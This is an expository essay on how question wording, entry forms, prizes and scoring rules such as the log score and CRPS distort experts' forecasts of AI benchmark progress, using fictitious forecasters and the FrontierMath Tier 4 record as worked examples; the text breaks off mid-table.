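# How question formats and scoring rules distort expert forecasts of AI capabilities

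## From an expert's belief to a published forecast

Forecasts of AI progress estimate what AI systems will be able to do, and by when. Governments, companies and research groups use them to judge how soon they need to prepare for a capability. Some forecasters extend a measured trend. Others ask people who know the field, through interviews, surveys, tournaments and prediction markets, where participants trade on outcomes. This second approach is about as old as AI research. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) traces it to a poll of attendees at the Dartmouth conference in the 1950s, which gave the field its name.

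The public usually sees only a single number or curve. To produce it, somebody writes a question and experts answer through an input form, sometimes with a payment or ranking that depends on their answers. An analyst then often fits curves to the answers and averages them. Any of these steps can change the published forecast. This matters most when the forecast turns out badly wrong, because the error may have come from the experts' beliefs or from the procedure.

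An expert's *belief* is the probability distribution the expert holds over the possible outcomes before any form or payment influences it. The *report* is what the expert enters on the form. A *distortion* is a difference between the belief and the published forecast caused by the question, the form, the payment or later processing.

### One fictitious forecast

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a set way of marking them, which lets developers and outsiders compare AI systems. Imagine one with 100 mathematics problems. The best AI system so far has solved 10, and someone asks an expert, Ruth, what the best score will be a year from now. Ruth expects steady progress, which would put the score somewhere between the teens and the thirties. She has also heard of a new training method. If it works, she thinks, the score could go well past 60, and she gives that about one chance in four.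 Her belief in full looks like this:

| Best score in a year | Ruth's probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 | 20% | 20% |
| 20 to 30 | 30% | 50% |
| 30 to 40 | 15% | 65% |
| 40 to 50 | 5% | 70% |
| 50 to 60 | 5% | 75% |
| 60 to 70 | 10% | 85% |
| 70 to 80 | 10% | 95% |
| 80 to 90 | 4% | 99% |
| 90 to 100 | 1% | 100% |

If the probability is spread evenly within each range, its *density* is the probability on each point of the score. Ruth's density is 3% per point between scores of 20 and 30, 0.5% between 40 and 60, and 1% between 60 and 80. A graph of it would have two humps with a trough between them.

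The *cumulative distribution function*, or CDF, is the running total in the right-hand column, which gives the probability of a score at or below each point. A *quantile* is the score at which that total reaches a given probability. Half of Ruth's probability lies at or below 30, so 30 is her 50% quantile, or median. Her 10% quantile is 15 and her 90% quantile is 75. The range from 15 to 75 is therefore her 80% *credible interval*, which she believes has an 80% chance of containing the result.

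The *standard deviation*, the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, measures a distribution's width. Ruth's mean is about 39 and her standard deviation about 23 points. Those two numbers fully determine a *normal* curve, the symmetrical bell shape, but not Ruth's distribution. A normal curve with her mean and standard deviation has 31% of its probability between 40 and 60, where she puts 10%. It also has about 10% below today's best score, even though the best score cannot go down.

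The far ends of a distribution are its *tails*. Ruth's upper tail is thin but not negligible, with 5% above 80.

### Where the number can change

Before Ruth can answer, somebody has to turn a topic into a question, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues point out that a forecasting target usually has to be well specified, with an unambiguous outcome, to be worth much. For example, Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, a question on a play-money market, concerns the best result on a mathematics benchmark by the end of 2026. Its rules exclude systems that submit several answers and keep whichever one the grader accepts. They also limit the computing cost to what a human solver would have cost in wages, and give one named person the final say on the outcome. A forecaster who assumes unlimited attempts is therefore answering a different question. Some questions never get an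 answer. The forecasting site Metaculus annulled the part of its *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks* that covered the same benchmark.

Even when the meaning is clear, the format can change what people think of or say. "How likely is a score above 60?" and "Which score has a 25% chance of being beaten?" have matching answers in Ruth's table. But few people have such a table in mind, and most work out an answer when asked. Mentioning 60 may remind Ruth of the new training method, while the other wording may leave her thinking about steady progress. Answer ranges could have a similar effect. The Manifold market has eight, from "under 30%" to "90% or above". A form that split the low scores finely and grouped everything above 50 might draw more attention to the low ones. Cases like these cast some doubt on the idea that people hold a belief before they are asked about it.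 But if similar people give different answers to two equivalent formats, at least one format is misleading its readers.

Even when Ruth knows exactly what she thinks, the form may not let her enter it. Suppose it accepts only a normal curve with a standard deviation of at most 10 points. (A contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind had a width limit of this kind.) If Ruth centers the widest permitted curve on her median of 30, it puts about 0.1% of the probability above 60, where she would put 25%. Centering it on her mean of 39 raises that to about 2%.

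Payment can lead forecasters to report something other than what they believe, even on a form that accepts any shape. A proper scoring rule is a formula that gives forecasters their best expected score when they report their beliefs. With such a rule, Ruth has no reason to enter anything else. But if only the best of 200 entrants wins a prize, a spread-out forecast will seldom come first, and Ruth may do better to put nearly all her probability on scores between 60 and 70. Readers would then see near-certainty about a range she believes has a 10% chance. Less extreme payment schemes can also change her answer. If the organizers want a single number and the reward shrinks in proportion to the distance from the outcome, Ruth's best answer is her median, 30. If it shrinks with the square of the distance, her best answer is her mean, 39, although her belief is the same.

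Later processing can alter Ruth's forecast even if she reported her belief accurately. Suppose she enters her median of 30 and her interval from 15 to 75, and an analyst then fits a normal curve. Because a normal curve is symmetrical, one that matches her interval must have its median at the midpoint, 45, so the analyst cannot match both her interval and her median.

The analyst must also choose how to average forecasts. Suppose a colleague of Ruth's is certain that the score will fall between 60 and 80 and thinks every value in that range is equally likely. The average of their two medians is 50, a score that Ruth considers unlikely and the colleague considers impossible. If the analyst instead averages their two CDFs point by point, the resulting median is 64. Either method is defensible, but a reader who sees only "the group's median forecast" cannot tell which one was used. Large panels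 routinely have to make such choices. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, has an appendix on how to estimate a pooled distribution.

A normal curve can distort a forecast when the expert enters it or when an analyst processes it later. Anyone with access to the original answers can redo the analyst's work, but if the entry form imposed the curve, nobody recorded what the experts thought.

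### When the belief itself is wrong

Suppose the best score at the end of the year is 85. Ruth had given scores above 80 a 5% chance. On the form with the width limit, her published forecast, centered on her median, would have given those scores a chance of about one in 3.5 million. That difference is distortion that a better form would have removed.

Apart from any effect of the form, Ruth's estimate of one in twenty may have been too low because she underrated the training method. A better form would then have published her estimate more accurately without correcting her error. Or she may have made no error, since events with a 5% chance do happen about one time in twenty. Telling these apart requires checking many forecasts to see how often the events happened, because a single outcome is not enough.

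Distortion and misjudgment can also offset each other. If an expert is overconfident and the procedure adds uncertainty to their answers, the published forecast may be better than the belief behind it. A good track record therefore doesn't prove that the procedure conveyed what people thought.

### A benchmark that filled up in fourteen months

The width and tails of a forecast matter more in AI because benchmark scores often rise much faster than a few points a year. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems from the research organization Epoch AI. Its most difficult part, Tier 4, had 50 research-level problems at launch. Research in Poland (2025) reported that Bartosz Naskręcki, a mathematician who wrote one of them, doubted that anyone in the world could solve all 50.

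When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 on July 11, 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位). Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*, a market that opened the same day, gives a more exact figure of 6.25%, or three of the 48 scored problems (two others are public samples). Wolf (2025) noted that week in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* that most leading models solved none.

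OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro later raised the record to 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and by the spring of 2026 GPT-5.4 Pro had reached 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra*, results table). It also solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that the tier no longer separates the best systems.

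The launch score and the September score are based on slightly different sets of problems. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed 7, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. That left 43 problems, two of them public, so 97.6% corresponds to 40 of the 41 scored problems. Faulty problems can lower the score of a system that solves them correctly, so some of the rise after the spring may come from these changes. They cannot account for most of the rise, because the record had already gone from three problems to 18 on the old set. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has had access to 28 of the original 48 scored problems, but GPT-5.4 Pro solved a larger share of the 20 that Epoch AI had held back than of those 28.

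Suppose that, at launch, a forecaster thought the most likely score for September 2026 was 20%. A form with a ten-point width limit would have put the probability of a score above 90% at roughly one in a trillion. People planning for AI systems that can do research mathematics need that part of the forecast, but they can learn nothing from it if the form forces it to nearly zero.

A question format without a width limit does not guarantee a fat tail. On the Manifold market for the end of 2026, prices implied a 4% chance of a final score of 90% or more and a 57% chance of one between 60% and 80%, when traders were already discussing GPT-5.4 Pro's score of 38%. The 4% may have been a misjudgment, a reasonable estimate for an unlikely event that then happened, or partly a product of how the market works. We can't tell which from the price alone.

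FrontierMath is not the only benchmark to saturate quickly. Many tests meant to challenge AI systems for years were saturated within months, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked. But not every score jumps. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of 68 problems on a companion benchmark of open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, 量子位 reported. An honest forecast for a new benchmark may need to put substantial probability on low scores as well as high ones, and may well have two humps, like Ruth's.

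### How anyone could know

Nobody can observe Ruth's belief directly. Researchers can learn it only by asking a question in some form, so they have to find distortions by calculation or comparison.

Researchers can work out mathematically which report earns the best expected score for a given belief under a scoring rule. They can prove this way that a form or a prize gives an honest forecaster a reason to report something other than their belief, but they need experiments to learn whether real forecasters notice. If they randomly assign people to two formats, they can attribute a difference in the answers to the format, although participants in a laboratory may not behave as AI experts do when forecasting their own field.

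Surveys that ask AI researchers the same question in two ways reach the right people, and they can also assign the wordings at random. But many of the milestones they ask about are years or decades away, so a gap between the answers shows that wording matters but not which answer is closer to the truth. Sarma and colleagues add that experts have no track record on the arrival of human-level AI in particular, so nobody can check their calibration, which is how well their stated probabilities match how often things happen.

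Forecasts from platforms and yearly surveys can be compared with what happened. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, for example, reviews a survey in which AI Digest asked people to forecast benchmark results for 2025. Such records show how far off the published forecasts were, but they are weaker evidence of why. Platforms differ in their users, input forms and rewards, so a comparison between two platforms combines the effects of all three.

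## What proper scoring rules guarantee, and how the log score and CRPS differ

Calculation is the most certain way to find distortion, and it works best on scoring rules. A *scoring rule* is a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number, called a score. Forecasting platforms use these scores to rank and pay people, and researchers use them to compare forecasts. The idea comes from meteorology. In 1950, Brier set out to find a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*).

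Write S(P, y) for the score that a forecaster gets for reporting the distribution P when the outcome is y, and let higher scores be better. A forecaster whose belief is Q can work out what to expect from any report P. She averages S(P, y) over the possible outcomes, giving each outcome the weight that Q gives it. Call that average S(P, Q). In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) define a rule as *proper* if

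S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q) for every belief Q and every report P,

and as *strictly proper* if the two sides are equal only when P and Q are the same. An honest forecaster may still lose to someone with a worse forecast on a single question, because the inequality concerns averages.

### Why the simplest rule fails

Ruth, the fictitious expert, thinks there is one chance in four that the best benchmark score will exceed 60. The simplest rule would pay her the probability she put on whatever happened. If she reports r, she gets r when the score exceeds 60 and 1 − r when it does not, so she expects

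0.25r + 0.75(1 − r) = 0.75 − 0.5r.

This is largest at r = 0. The rule pays her to call a score above 60 impossible.

The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If Ruth reports r, her expected Brier score is 0.25(1 − r)² + 0.75r², which simplifies to (r − 0.25)² + 0.1875 and is smallest at r = 0.25. The *log score* is the logarithm of the probability assigned to what happened, so her expected log score is 0.25 ln r + 0.75 ln(1 − r). Its slope is 0.25/r − 0.75/(1 − r), which is also zero at r = 0.25.

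| Ruth's report | Linear score (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.750 | 0.250 | minus infinity |
| 5% | 0.725 | 0.228 | −0.787 |
| 25% (her belief) | 0.625 | 0.188 | −0.562 |
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.250 | −0.693 |

Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* makes the same point with a fair die. A forecaster who gives a six its true probability of one in six has an expected linear score of 0.72, but she can raise it to 0.80 by saying 5%.

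The linear rule does more damage when the forecast is a whole distribution. If Ruth's reward is the density she placed on the final score, it averages 0.018 when she reports honestly and 0.030 when she moves all her probability into the range from 20 to 30, where her density is highest. The published forecast would then lose its entire upper hump. Gneiting and Raftery discuss other rules that look reasonable but are improper, including one that adds the forecast's variance to the squared error of its mean. Under that rule, a forecaster does best by reporting her mean with complete certainty.

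### The curve behind every proper rule

For a yes-or-no event, every proper rule corresponds to a curve that shows the score an honest forecaster expects at each probability p they might assign to the event. For the Brier score, with its sign reversed so that higher is better, the curve is −p(1 − p). It is a shallow bowl, with a value of zero at p = 0 and p = 1 and a minimum of −0.25 at p = 0.5.

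The tangent to this curve at a report r shows how that report would score. Its height at the right-hand edge is the score if the event happens, and its height at the left-hand edge is the score if it doesn't. At r = 0.25 these heights are −0.5625 and −0.0625, the two Brier scores for that report. In between, the tangent's height at any belief p is the score that someone with that belief would expect from reporting r. Because the curve is bowl-shaped, it never dips below its tangents. So at Ruth's belief of 0.25, no tangent is higher than the one that touches the curve there, which means that no report has a higher expected score than the honest one.

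The argument also runs backwards. Under any rule, each report gives a straight line of this kind. If the rule is proper, the honest score at each belief is the height of the highest line, and the upper edge of a set of straight lines is always bowl-shaped, or *convex*. McCarthy, better known for designing the programming language Lisp, stated the result for a finite number of outcomes in 1956, and Savage developed it in 1971. Gneiting and Raftery proved a general version. Apart from technical conditions on infinite scores, a rule is proper exactly when it has the form

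S(P, y) = G(P) − ∫ G\*(P, x) dP(x) + G\*(P, y),

where G is a convex function that gives the honest forecaster's expected score, and G\* is its slope at P. If G is strictly convex, the rule is strictly proper.

Any convex curve gives a proper rule, so there are infinitely many. They differ in how much expected score a forecaster loses by reporting a probability other than the one they believe. This loss is the gap between the curve and the tangent. The Brier curve bends equally everywhere, while the log score's curve, p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), bends more and more sharply toward 0 and 1. Suppose one forecaster believes 1% and reports 0.1%, while another believes 50% and reports 49.1%. Both lose the same expected Brier score, less than 0.0001, but the first loses almost 90 times as much expected log score as the second. Metaculus gives this sensitivity to very low and very high probabilities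 as a reason for using log scores, since it wants good forecasts of consequential tail events.

### What the guarantee assumes

The inequality compares an honest report with every alternative, so it applies only if the forecaster can enter the honest report. When a form accepts only certain distributions, propriety alone does not determine what she should enter.

The guarantee also holds only if the forecaster cares about nothing but her expected score. Someone who wants to finish first, or to avoid a very bad result, has a different aim. Organizers can also undo the guarantee by processing the scores. Weather forecasters often use *skill scores*, which express a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast as a share of the largest possible improvement. Gneiting and Raftery warn that these are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, although for the Brier score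 the advantage of misreporting shrinks as the number of forecasts grows.

The guarantee also requires that somebody observe the outcome. If the organizers are more likely to annul a question under some outcomes than others, the forecaster's best report is her belief given that the question is not annulled. Suppose Ruth expects that if any score passes 80, the owners will withdraw the benchmark and the organizers will annul the question. The 5% she puts above 80 can't improve her score, so her best report leaves it out and scales up the rest, which lowers her published chance of a score above 60 from 25% to 21%.

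The guarantee also assumes that the forecaster knows her own belief. Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, consider a forecaster who holds a firm opinion but suspects that it may be wrong. Suppose she would enter a normal curve with standard deviation s, but thinks the right width is equally likely to be half or double that. Her belief is then a blend of two normal curves, and both the log score and CRPS (continuous ranked probability score) give her the best expected score for entering that blend. If she enters a single normal curve instead, her best width is about 1.46s under the log score and 1.15s under CRPS. They prove that widening the curve in this way improves the expected score under fairly general conditions, even if the forecaster knows only that her width is as likely to be too large as too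 small by any given factor. I would not call this a failure of propriety, but two proper rules can lead the same uncertain person to give different forecasts.

Finally, a proper rule gives the true distribution the best expected score, but propriety doesn't determine how the other forecasts rank. Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasts differently even with unlimited data. Since every real forecast is imperfect, the choice of rule can affect which forecasts rank higher.

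### Two scores for a whole distribution

For a numerical outcome, such as a benchmark score or a date, the log score is

ln f(y),

where f(y) is the reported density at the outcome. CRPS, which Matheson and Winkler introduced in 1976, uses the reported CDF, F:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx.

The term 1{x ≥ y} is a step function, which is 0 below the outcome and 1 from the outcome upward. A perfect forecast would match the step exactly. CRPS squares the vertical gap between the two lines and adds it up along the axis, so lower is better. At each point x the squared gap is the Brier score for the question "Will the outcome be at most x?", which makes CRPS a sum of Brier scores over every possible threshold. An equivalent formula is

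CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast. The first term is the average distance from the forecast to the outcome, and the second gives back part of that distance to forecasts that admitted a wide spread.

Suppose again that the best benchmark score turns out to be 85, where Ruth's honest report had a density of 0.4% per point. Here is how each rule scores that report and the normal curve that the ten-point width limit would have forced her to enter.

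| Report | Log score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth's belief | −5.5 | 33.7 points |
| Normal curve, center 30, standard deviation 10 | −18.3 | 49.4 points |

The difference in log score means the honest report's density at 85 was about 370,000 times the other report's. By CRPS, the honest report was about a third better. Both rules favor the honest report, but only the log score shows that the other report had nearly ruled out the outcome.

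### Near misses and forecasts with two humps

The log score is *local*, meaning it depends only on the density the forecast gave to the value that occurred. Bernardo showed in 1979 that, under mild conditions, no other proper rule for continuous outcomes has this property, apart from trivial rescalings of the log score. He thought a scientist's conclusions should be judged only by the probability they gave to the truth. Gneiting and Raftery call this debatable, since meteorologists have long wanted rules that give credit for near misses. If the outcome is 62, a forecaster who was certain it would be between 63 and 65 and one who was certain it would be between 20 and 22 both get a log score of minus infinity, but their CRPS values are 1.7 and 40.7.

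Gneiting and Raftery consider such credit especially desirable for forecasts with several humps. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Du, 2020) argues almost the opposite. For any given forecast, CRPS is best when the outcome lands on the forecast's median, however little probability lies there. A forecaster who thinks a new training method will either fail or succeed might put half her probability between 10 and 20 and half between 70 and 80. An outcome of 75, in the middle of a hump, gives a CRPS of 15.4, while an outcome of 45, to which she gave no probability, gives a better (lower) score of 14.2.

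Du's example shows that a single good CRPS is weak evidence that a forecaster anticipated the outcome. It does not show that CRPS rewards dishonesty, because her honest report still has the best expected score, given that she doesn't expect 45 to happen. When Metaculus surveyed its users on the choice of score, many found it odd that local scores ignore how close a forecast was, but many also found the alternative unintuitive for forecasts with two peaks. With opinion split, Metaculus kept the local score.

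### Units and axes

CRPS is measured in the units of the outcome, such as benchmark points or years. For a forecast that names one value with certainty, it equals the absolute error, so it can be used to compare point forecasts directly with full distributions. But CRPS penalizes errors in proportion to their absolute size, as *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* (2019) explains, so when scores are averaged over unlike questions, a question with large numbers and wide uncertainty can dominate the average. The paper also studies a scaled version that penalizes relative errors.

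A log score means little on its own because it depends on the units of the quantity being forecast. Changing a benchmark from percentages to fractions multiplies every density by 100, which raises every log score by 4.6 if the logarithms are natural. The difference between two forecasters' scores stays the same, and it measures how much more density one of them put on the outcome. An advantage of one *nat*, the unit for natural logarithms, means 2.7 times as much density, and an advantage of one *bit*, the unit for base-2 logarithms, means twice as much.

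The difference between two forecasters' log scores also stays the same when the axis changes from linear to logarithmic. Any smooth one-to-one change of axis multiplies both forecasters' densities at the outcome by the same factor, which cancels when one log score is subtracted from the other. Du proves this.

Unlike the log score, CRPS can rank forecasters differently depending on the axis. Suppose two people forecast the length of the longest software task that an AI system will complete, one saying 1 hour and the other 10 hours, both with certainty. If the answer is 4 hours, their errors on a linear axis are 3 and 6 hours, so the first forecaster wins. On a logarithmic axis, the second wins, because the first was off by a factor of 4 and the second by a factor of 2.5. Du finds the same reversal with full probability distributions, in an example that converts wind speed to wind power by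 cubing it. Quantities such as computing power, cost and task length often grow by multiples, so an organizer who scores them with CRPS has to decide whether a miss by a given factor should be penalized equally at every level, and use a logarithmic axis if so.

### The price of a wrong width

Suppose a forecaster's belief is a normal curve with standard deviation s, and she reports a normal curve with the same center but standard deviation r. Averaging the log score over her belief gives −ln(r√(2π)) − s²/(2r²). Subtracting this from its value at r = s gives the expected cost of the wrong width:

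ln(r/s) + s²/(2r²) − ½.

For CRPS, the second formula above is the easier one. The difference between two independent normal variables is itself normal, its variance is the sum of theirs, and the average absolute value of a centered normal variable is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. The expected CRPS is therefore

√(2(r² + s²)/π) − r/√π.

At r = s it equals s/√π, or about 0.564s. The costs of other widths follow by subtraction.

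| Reported standard deviation | Cost in log score | Cost in CRPS | CRPS cost as a share of 0.564s |
|---|---|---|---|
| s/4 | 6.11 nats | 0.117s | 21% |
| s/2 | 0.81 nats | 0.046s | 8% |
| 2s | 0.32 nats | 0.092s | 16% |
| 4s | 0.92 nats | 0.469s | 83% |

The log score penalizes forecasts that are too narrow more than forecasts that are too wide, and CRPS does the opposite. Halving the width of a forecast brings about two and a half times the log score penalty of doubling it, but only half the CRPS penalty. A forecaster who names the center of her belief with complete certainty loses an unlimited amount of log score, but her expected CRPS rises by only 41%, the same increase as if she had reported a standard deviation 2.83 times too large.

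Neither rule rewards a forecaster for misstating the width of her distribution if she knows it. But small errors change her expected score so little that she has only a weak incentive to get the width exactly right. A curve 10% too wide raises the expected CRPS by about a quarter of one percent. The asymmetry matters more when someone must choose between forecasts that are all wrong.

Buchweitz and colleagues prove that the CRPS result holds for any shape of distribution, provided that the report has the same shape as the truth and differs only by stretching or shrinking around zero. The penalty for a report k times too wide is always k times the penalty for one k times too narrow. With the log score, which error gets the larger penalty depends on the family of distributions. The log score penalizes excess width less than excess narrowness for normal, exponential, Laplace and Weibull distributions,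 among others. It penalizes excess width more for the inverse gamma family, and both errors equally for the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution.

They also checked real forecasts. Among ten leading teams that forecast weekly Covid-19 deaths in US states, the four with the widest distributions ranked an average of two places higher under the log score than under CRPS, while the four with the narrowest ranked an average of 1.75 places higher under CRPS. One team went from sixth under the log score to second under CRPS, and another fell from fourth to eighth. Rankings of retail sales forecasts from a large competition shifted in the same directions. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) note in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* that statistical models fitted by CRPS also tend to give narrower distributions than those fitted by likelihood, which amounts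 to using the log score.

### Metaculus's record on AI questions

Metaculus used several of these scores to review its own forecasts about AI, covering 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 numerical ones. It compared two ways of combining its users' answers. The Community Prediction is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. The Metaculus Prediction gives more weight to users with good records and then *extremizes* the result, pushing it toward greater confidence to correct for systematic biases.

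| | Brier score, yes-or-no questions | CRPS, numerical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Uninformed baseline | 0.250 | 0.172 |

The baseline is a forecast of 50% on the yes-or-no questions and a flat distribution on the numerical ones. Metaculus rescaled each numerical question's range to 0 to 1, so its CRPS is an average of Brier scores over all thresholds. The figures in the right-hand column are lower partly because many of those thresholds are easy to forecast, as the lower baseline shows.

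On the numerical questions, the Community Prediction did better than the Metaculus Prediction under both CRPS and the log score. The platform's track-record page gave log scores of 0.969 for the Community Prediction and 0.842 for the Metaculus Prediction. A reader concluded that the two rules disagreed, because the review treated lower scores as better throughout, but Metaculus replied that higher was better for the log scores on that page.

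Metaculus regarded the two predictions as roughly level on CRPS but saw a clear lead for the Community Prediction on log score. Its explanation was that the Community Prediction had been overconfident on its worst questions and that extremizing made this worse. Rescaled CRPS cannot exceed 1, so it can add little to the penalty for a forecast that is already bad, while the log score's penalty has no limit. This fits the width calculation, but the two predictions also weight users differently, so the figures don't isolate the effect of extremizing. On the yes-or-no questions, which used the same two methods, the more confident Metaculus Prediction did better.

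### Choosing between them

The log score suits readers who would be badly hurt by an event the forecast had almost ruled out, such as a government planning for a sudden jump in AI capabilities. It also suits comparisons in which the choice of axis is arbitrary. But one very bad forecast can determine the average score over many questions, and critics object to making people assign tiny probabilities just to avoid an infinite penalty. Metaculus concedes that local scores, such as the log score, probably add noise in practice.

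Benchmarks pose a further problem for the log score. FrontierMath Tier 4 now has 41 scored problems, so its result can take only 42 values. A forecaster free to draw any density could put a narrow spike on each value, and her log score would grow without limit as the spikes narrowed. Gneiting and Raftery report that this happened in a forecasting challenge in 2005. Organizers can avoid the problem by asking for the probability of each possible value, or by using CRPS.

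CRPS suits users whose losses grow with the size of the miss, such as a company deciding how much computing capacity to order. It also works with point forecasts and with forecasts made up of simulated outcomes, which is one reason meteorologists like it. But it gives forecasters very little incentive to report the probability of rare, large jumps honestly. Ruth's honest report has an expected CRPS of 12.5 points. If she moved the 5% she puts above 80 into the range from 70 to 80, and so treated scores above 80 as impossible, she would worsen her expected CRPS by only 0.019 points, or 0.15%, but her expected log score by an infinite amount.

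### Weighted scores and the far tail

An organizer who cares mainly about high outcomes might decide to score only the questions on which one occurred. With the log score, this would pay every forecaster to put all her probability on high outcomes, since nothing else would ever count. *Weighted scores* change the emphasis without creating that incentive. The weighted version of CRPS is

∫ w(x)(F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx,

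where the organizer chooses the weights w(x) in advance. It is proper for any weights that are not negative, and strictly proper if they are all positive. The *censored likelihood score* does a similar job for the log score. Above a threshold it uses the density as usual, and below it uses only the total probability that the forecaster put there. *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) adds a scaled version of weighted CRPS, which charges for errors relative to the spread of the tail.

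If the organizers used a weighted CRPS that counted only the part of the axis above 80, ruling out those scores would worsen Ruth's expected CRPS by 3% instead of 0.15%. Her incentive to include them would be twenty times as large, but still small. The organizers would also learn nothing about the rest of her forecast, so they would need to combine the weighted score with an ordinary one.

Wessel and colleagues tested such combinations on models of British wind speeds. With ordinary scores, even their most flexible models gave unreliable probabilities for extreme winds. Adding a weighted score or a direct penalty for unreliable tails could improve those probabilities but worsen forecasts for ordinary winds.

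Weighting cannot solve every problem in the tail. For quantities without a natural ceiling, such as computing power or revenue, statisticians describe a heavy tail by its *tail index*, which measures how slowly the chance of exceeding a value falls as the value grows. *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference* (Bladt and Øhlenschlæger, 2026) summarizes negative results showing that, for any proper scoring rule, two forecasts with different tail indices can have scores as close as one likes. Taking the maximum of several rules does not help. Two forecasts can agree up to a very high value and differ only beyond it, where outcomes are too rare to affect the average score.

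A fixed threshold doesn't solve this either, because the forecasts may start to differ only far above it. Bladt and Øhlenschlæger instead score the largest observations relative to a threshold that rises as data accumulate. This is practical for an insurer with many claims, but most questions about AI capabilities produce only one outcome each.

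## What happens when the honest answer cannot be entered

A proper scoring rule is little help to a forecaster whose form rejects her honest report, because she has to choose among the reports the form accepts. *Elicitation for Aggregation* (2014) describes the general case, in which an organizer picks a set of permitted reports and a scoring rule, and each forecaster enters the permitted report with the highest expected score. Under a strictly proper rule, this is the report whose expected score is closest to that of the honest report she can't enter.

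*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) calls this expected loss the *divergence*, which works like a distance between belief and report. When a form requires every forecast to take a single shape, a forecaster therefore does best to enter the permitted curve with the smallest divergence from her belief. Each scoring rule has its own divergence, so the log score and CRPS can favor very different curves for the same belief.

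### How each score measures the distance

Write q for the density of the belief and p for the density of the report. The expected log score is ∫ q(x) ln p(x) dx, and an honest report would earn ∫ q(x) ln q(x) dx. The difference is

∫ q(x) ln(q(x)/p(x)) dx,

which is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*. It is never negative. The logarithm of any number t is at most t − 1, so the average of ln(p/q) is at most ∫ (p(x) − q(x)) dx, which is zero because both densities sum to one. The honest score doesn't depend on the report, so the report with the best expected log score is the one with the smallest divergence.

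For CRPS, take one threshold x at a time. Let Q be the believed probability of an outcome at or below x, and P the reported one. The score at that threshold is a Brier score, so the forecaster expects

Q(1 − P)² + (1 − Q)P² = (P − Q)² + Q(1 − Q).

Only the first term depends on the report. Summed over all thresholds, it gives ∫ (P(x) − Q(x))² dx, the squared distance between the two CDFs. Waghmare and Ziegel list both divergences and point out that the CRPS divergence is symmetric, so swapping belief and report leaves it unchanged. The same swap generally changes the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

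The Kullback-Leibler divergence depends on the ratio of the densities, so it grows without limit as the report's density approaches zero in a region where the belief has some probability. With CRPS, by contrast, leaving out a scenario that has a 20% chance opens a gap of at most 0.2 between the CDFs, which adds at most 0.04 (0.2 squared) to the distance per unit of the axis where the gap persists.

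### One belief and four reports

Karim, another fictitious expert, is forecasting a benchmark score in percent. He gives an 80% chance to ordinary progress, in which case his forecast is a normal curve with mean 12 and standard deviation 4. He gives a 20% chance to a breakthrough, in which case it is a normal curve with mean 45 and standard deviation 10. Overall, his median is 13.3, and he gives a 6.2% chance to a score above 50.

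His overall mean is 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 45 = 18.6. The variance within the two scenarios averages 0.8 × 16 + 0.2 × 100 = 32.8, and the gap between their means adds 0.8 × 0.2 × 33² = 174.2. The total variance is 207, so the standard deviation is 14.4.

Suppose the form accepts only normal curves. If Karim enters one with center c and standard deviation r, his expected log score is

−ln(r√(2π)) − (207 + (c − 18.6)²)/(2r²).

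His expected log score is highest when the curve is centered at c = 18.6, whatever its width. With that center, the best r² is 207. So he maximizes his expected log score by entering a curve with his own mean and standard deviation. Buchweitz and colleagues prove a similar matching result for several other families of curves, including exponential and gamma, when the belief is a blend of curves from the family.

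CRPS has no such shortcut, but setting the slope of the expected score to zero shows that the best center is the median of Karim's belief after adding normal noise with the same standard deviation as the reported curve. A very narrow report would therefore be centered at his median, and a wider one closer to his mean. Solving for center and width together gives a center of 15.0 and a standard deviation of 9.0.

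With an added width limit of 5, Karim uses the full 5 points under either rule, because both of the best curves are wider than that. The center stays at 18.6 under the log score. Under CRPS, the blur shrinks with the width, and the center moves down to 14.0.

| Form and scoring rule | Published median | Standard deviation | Chance of a score above 50 | Expected log score (higher is better) | Expected CRPS (lower is better) |
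|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karim's belief, any shape allowed | 13.3 | 14.4 | 6.2% | −3.47 | 6.95 |
| Normal only, log score | 18.6 | 14.4 | 1.5% | −4.09 | 7.81 |
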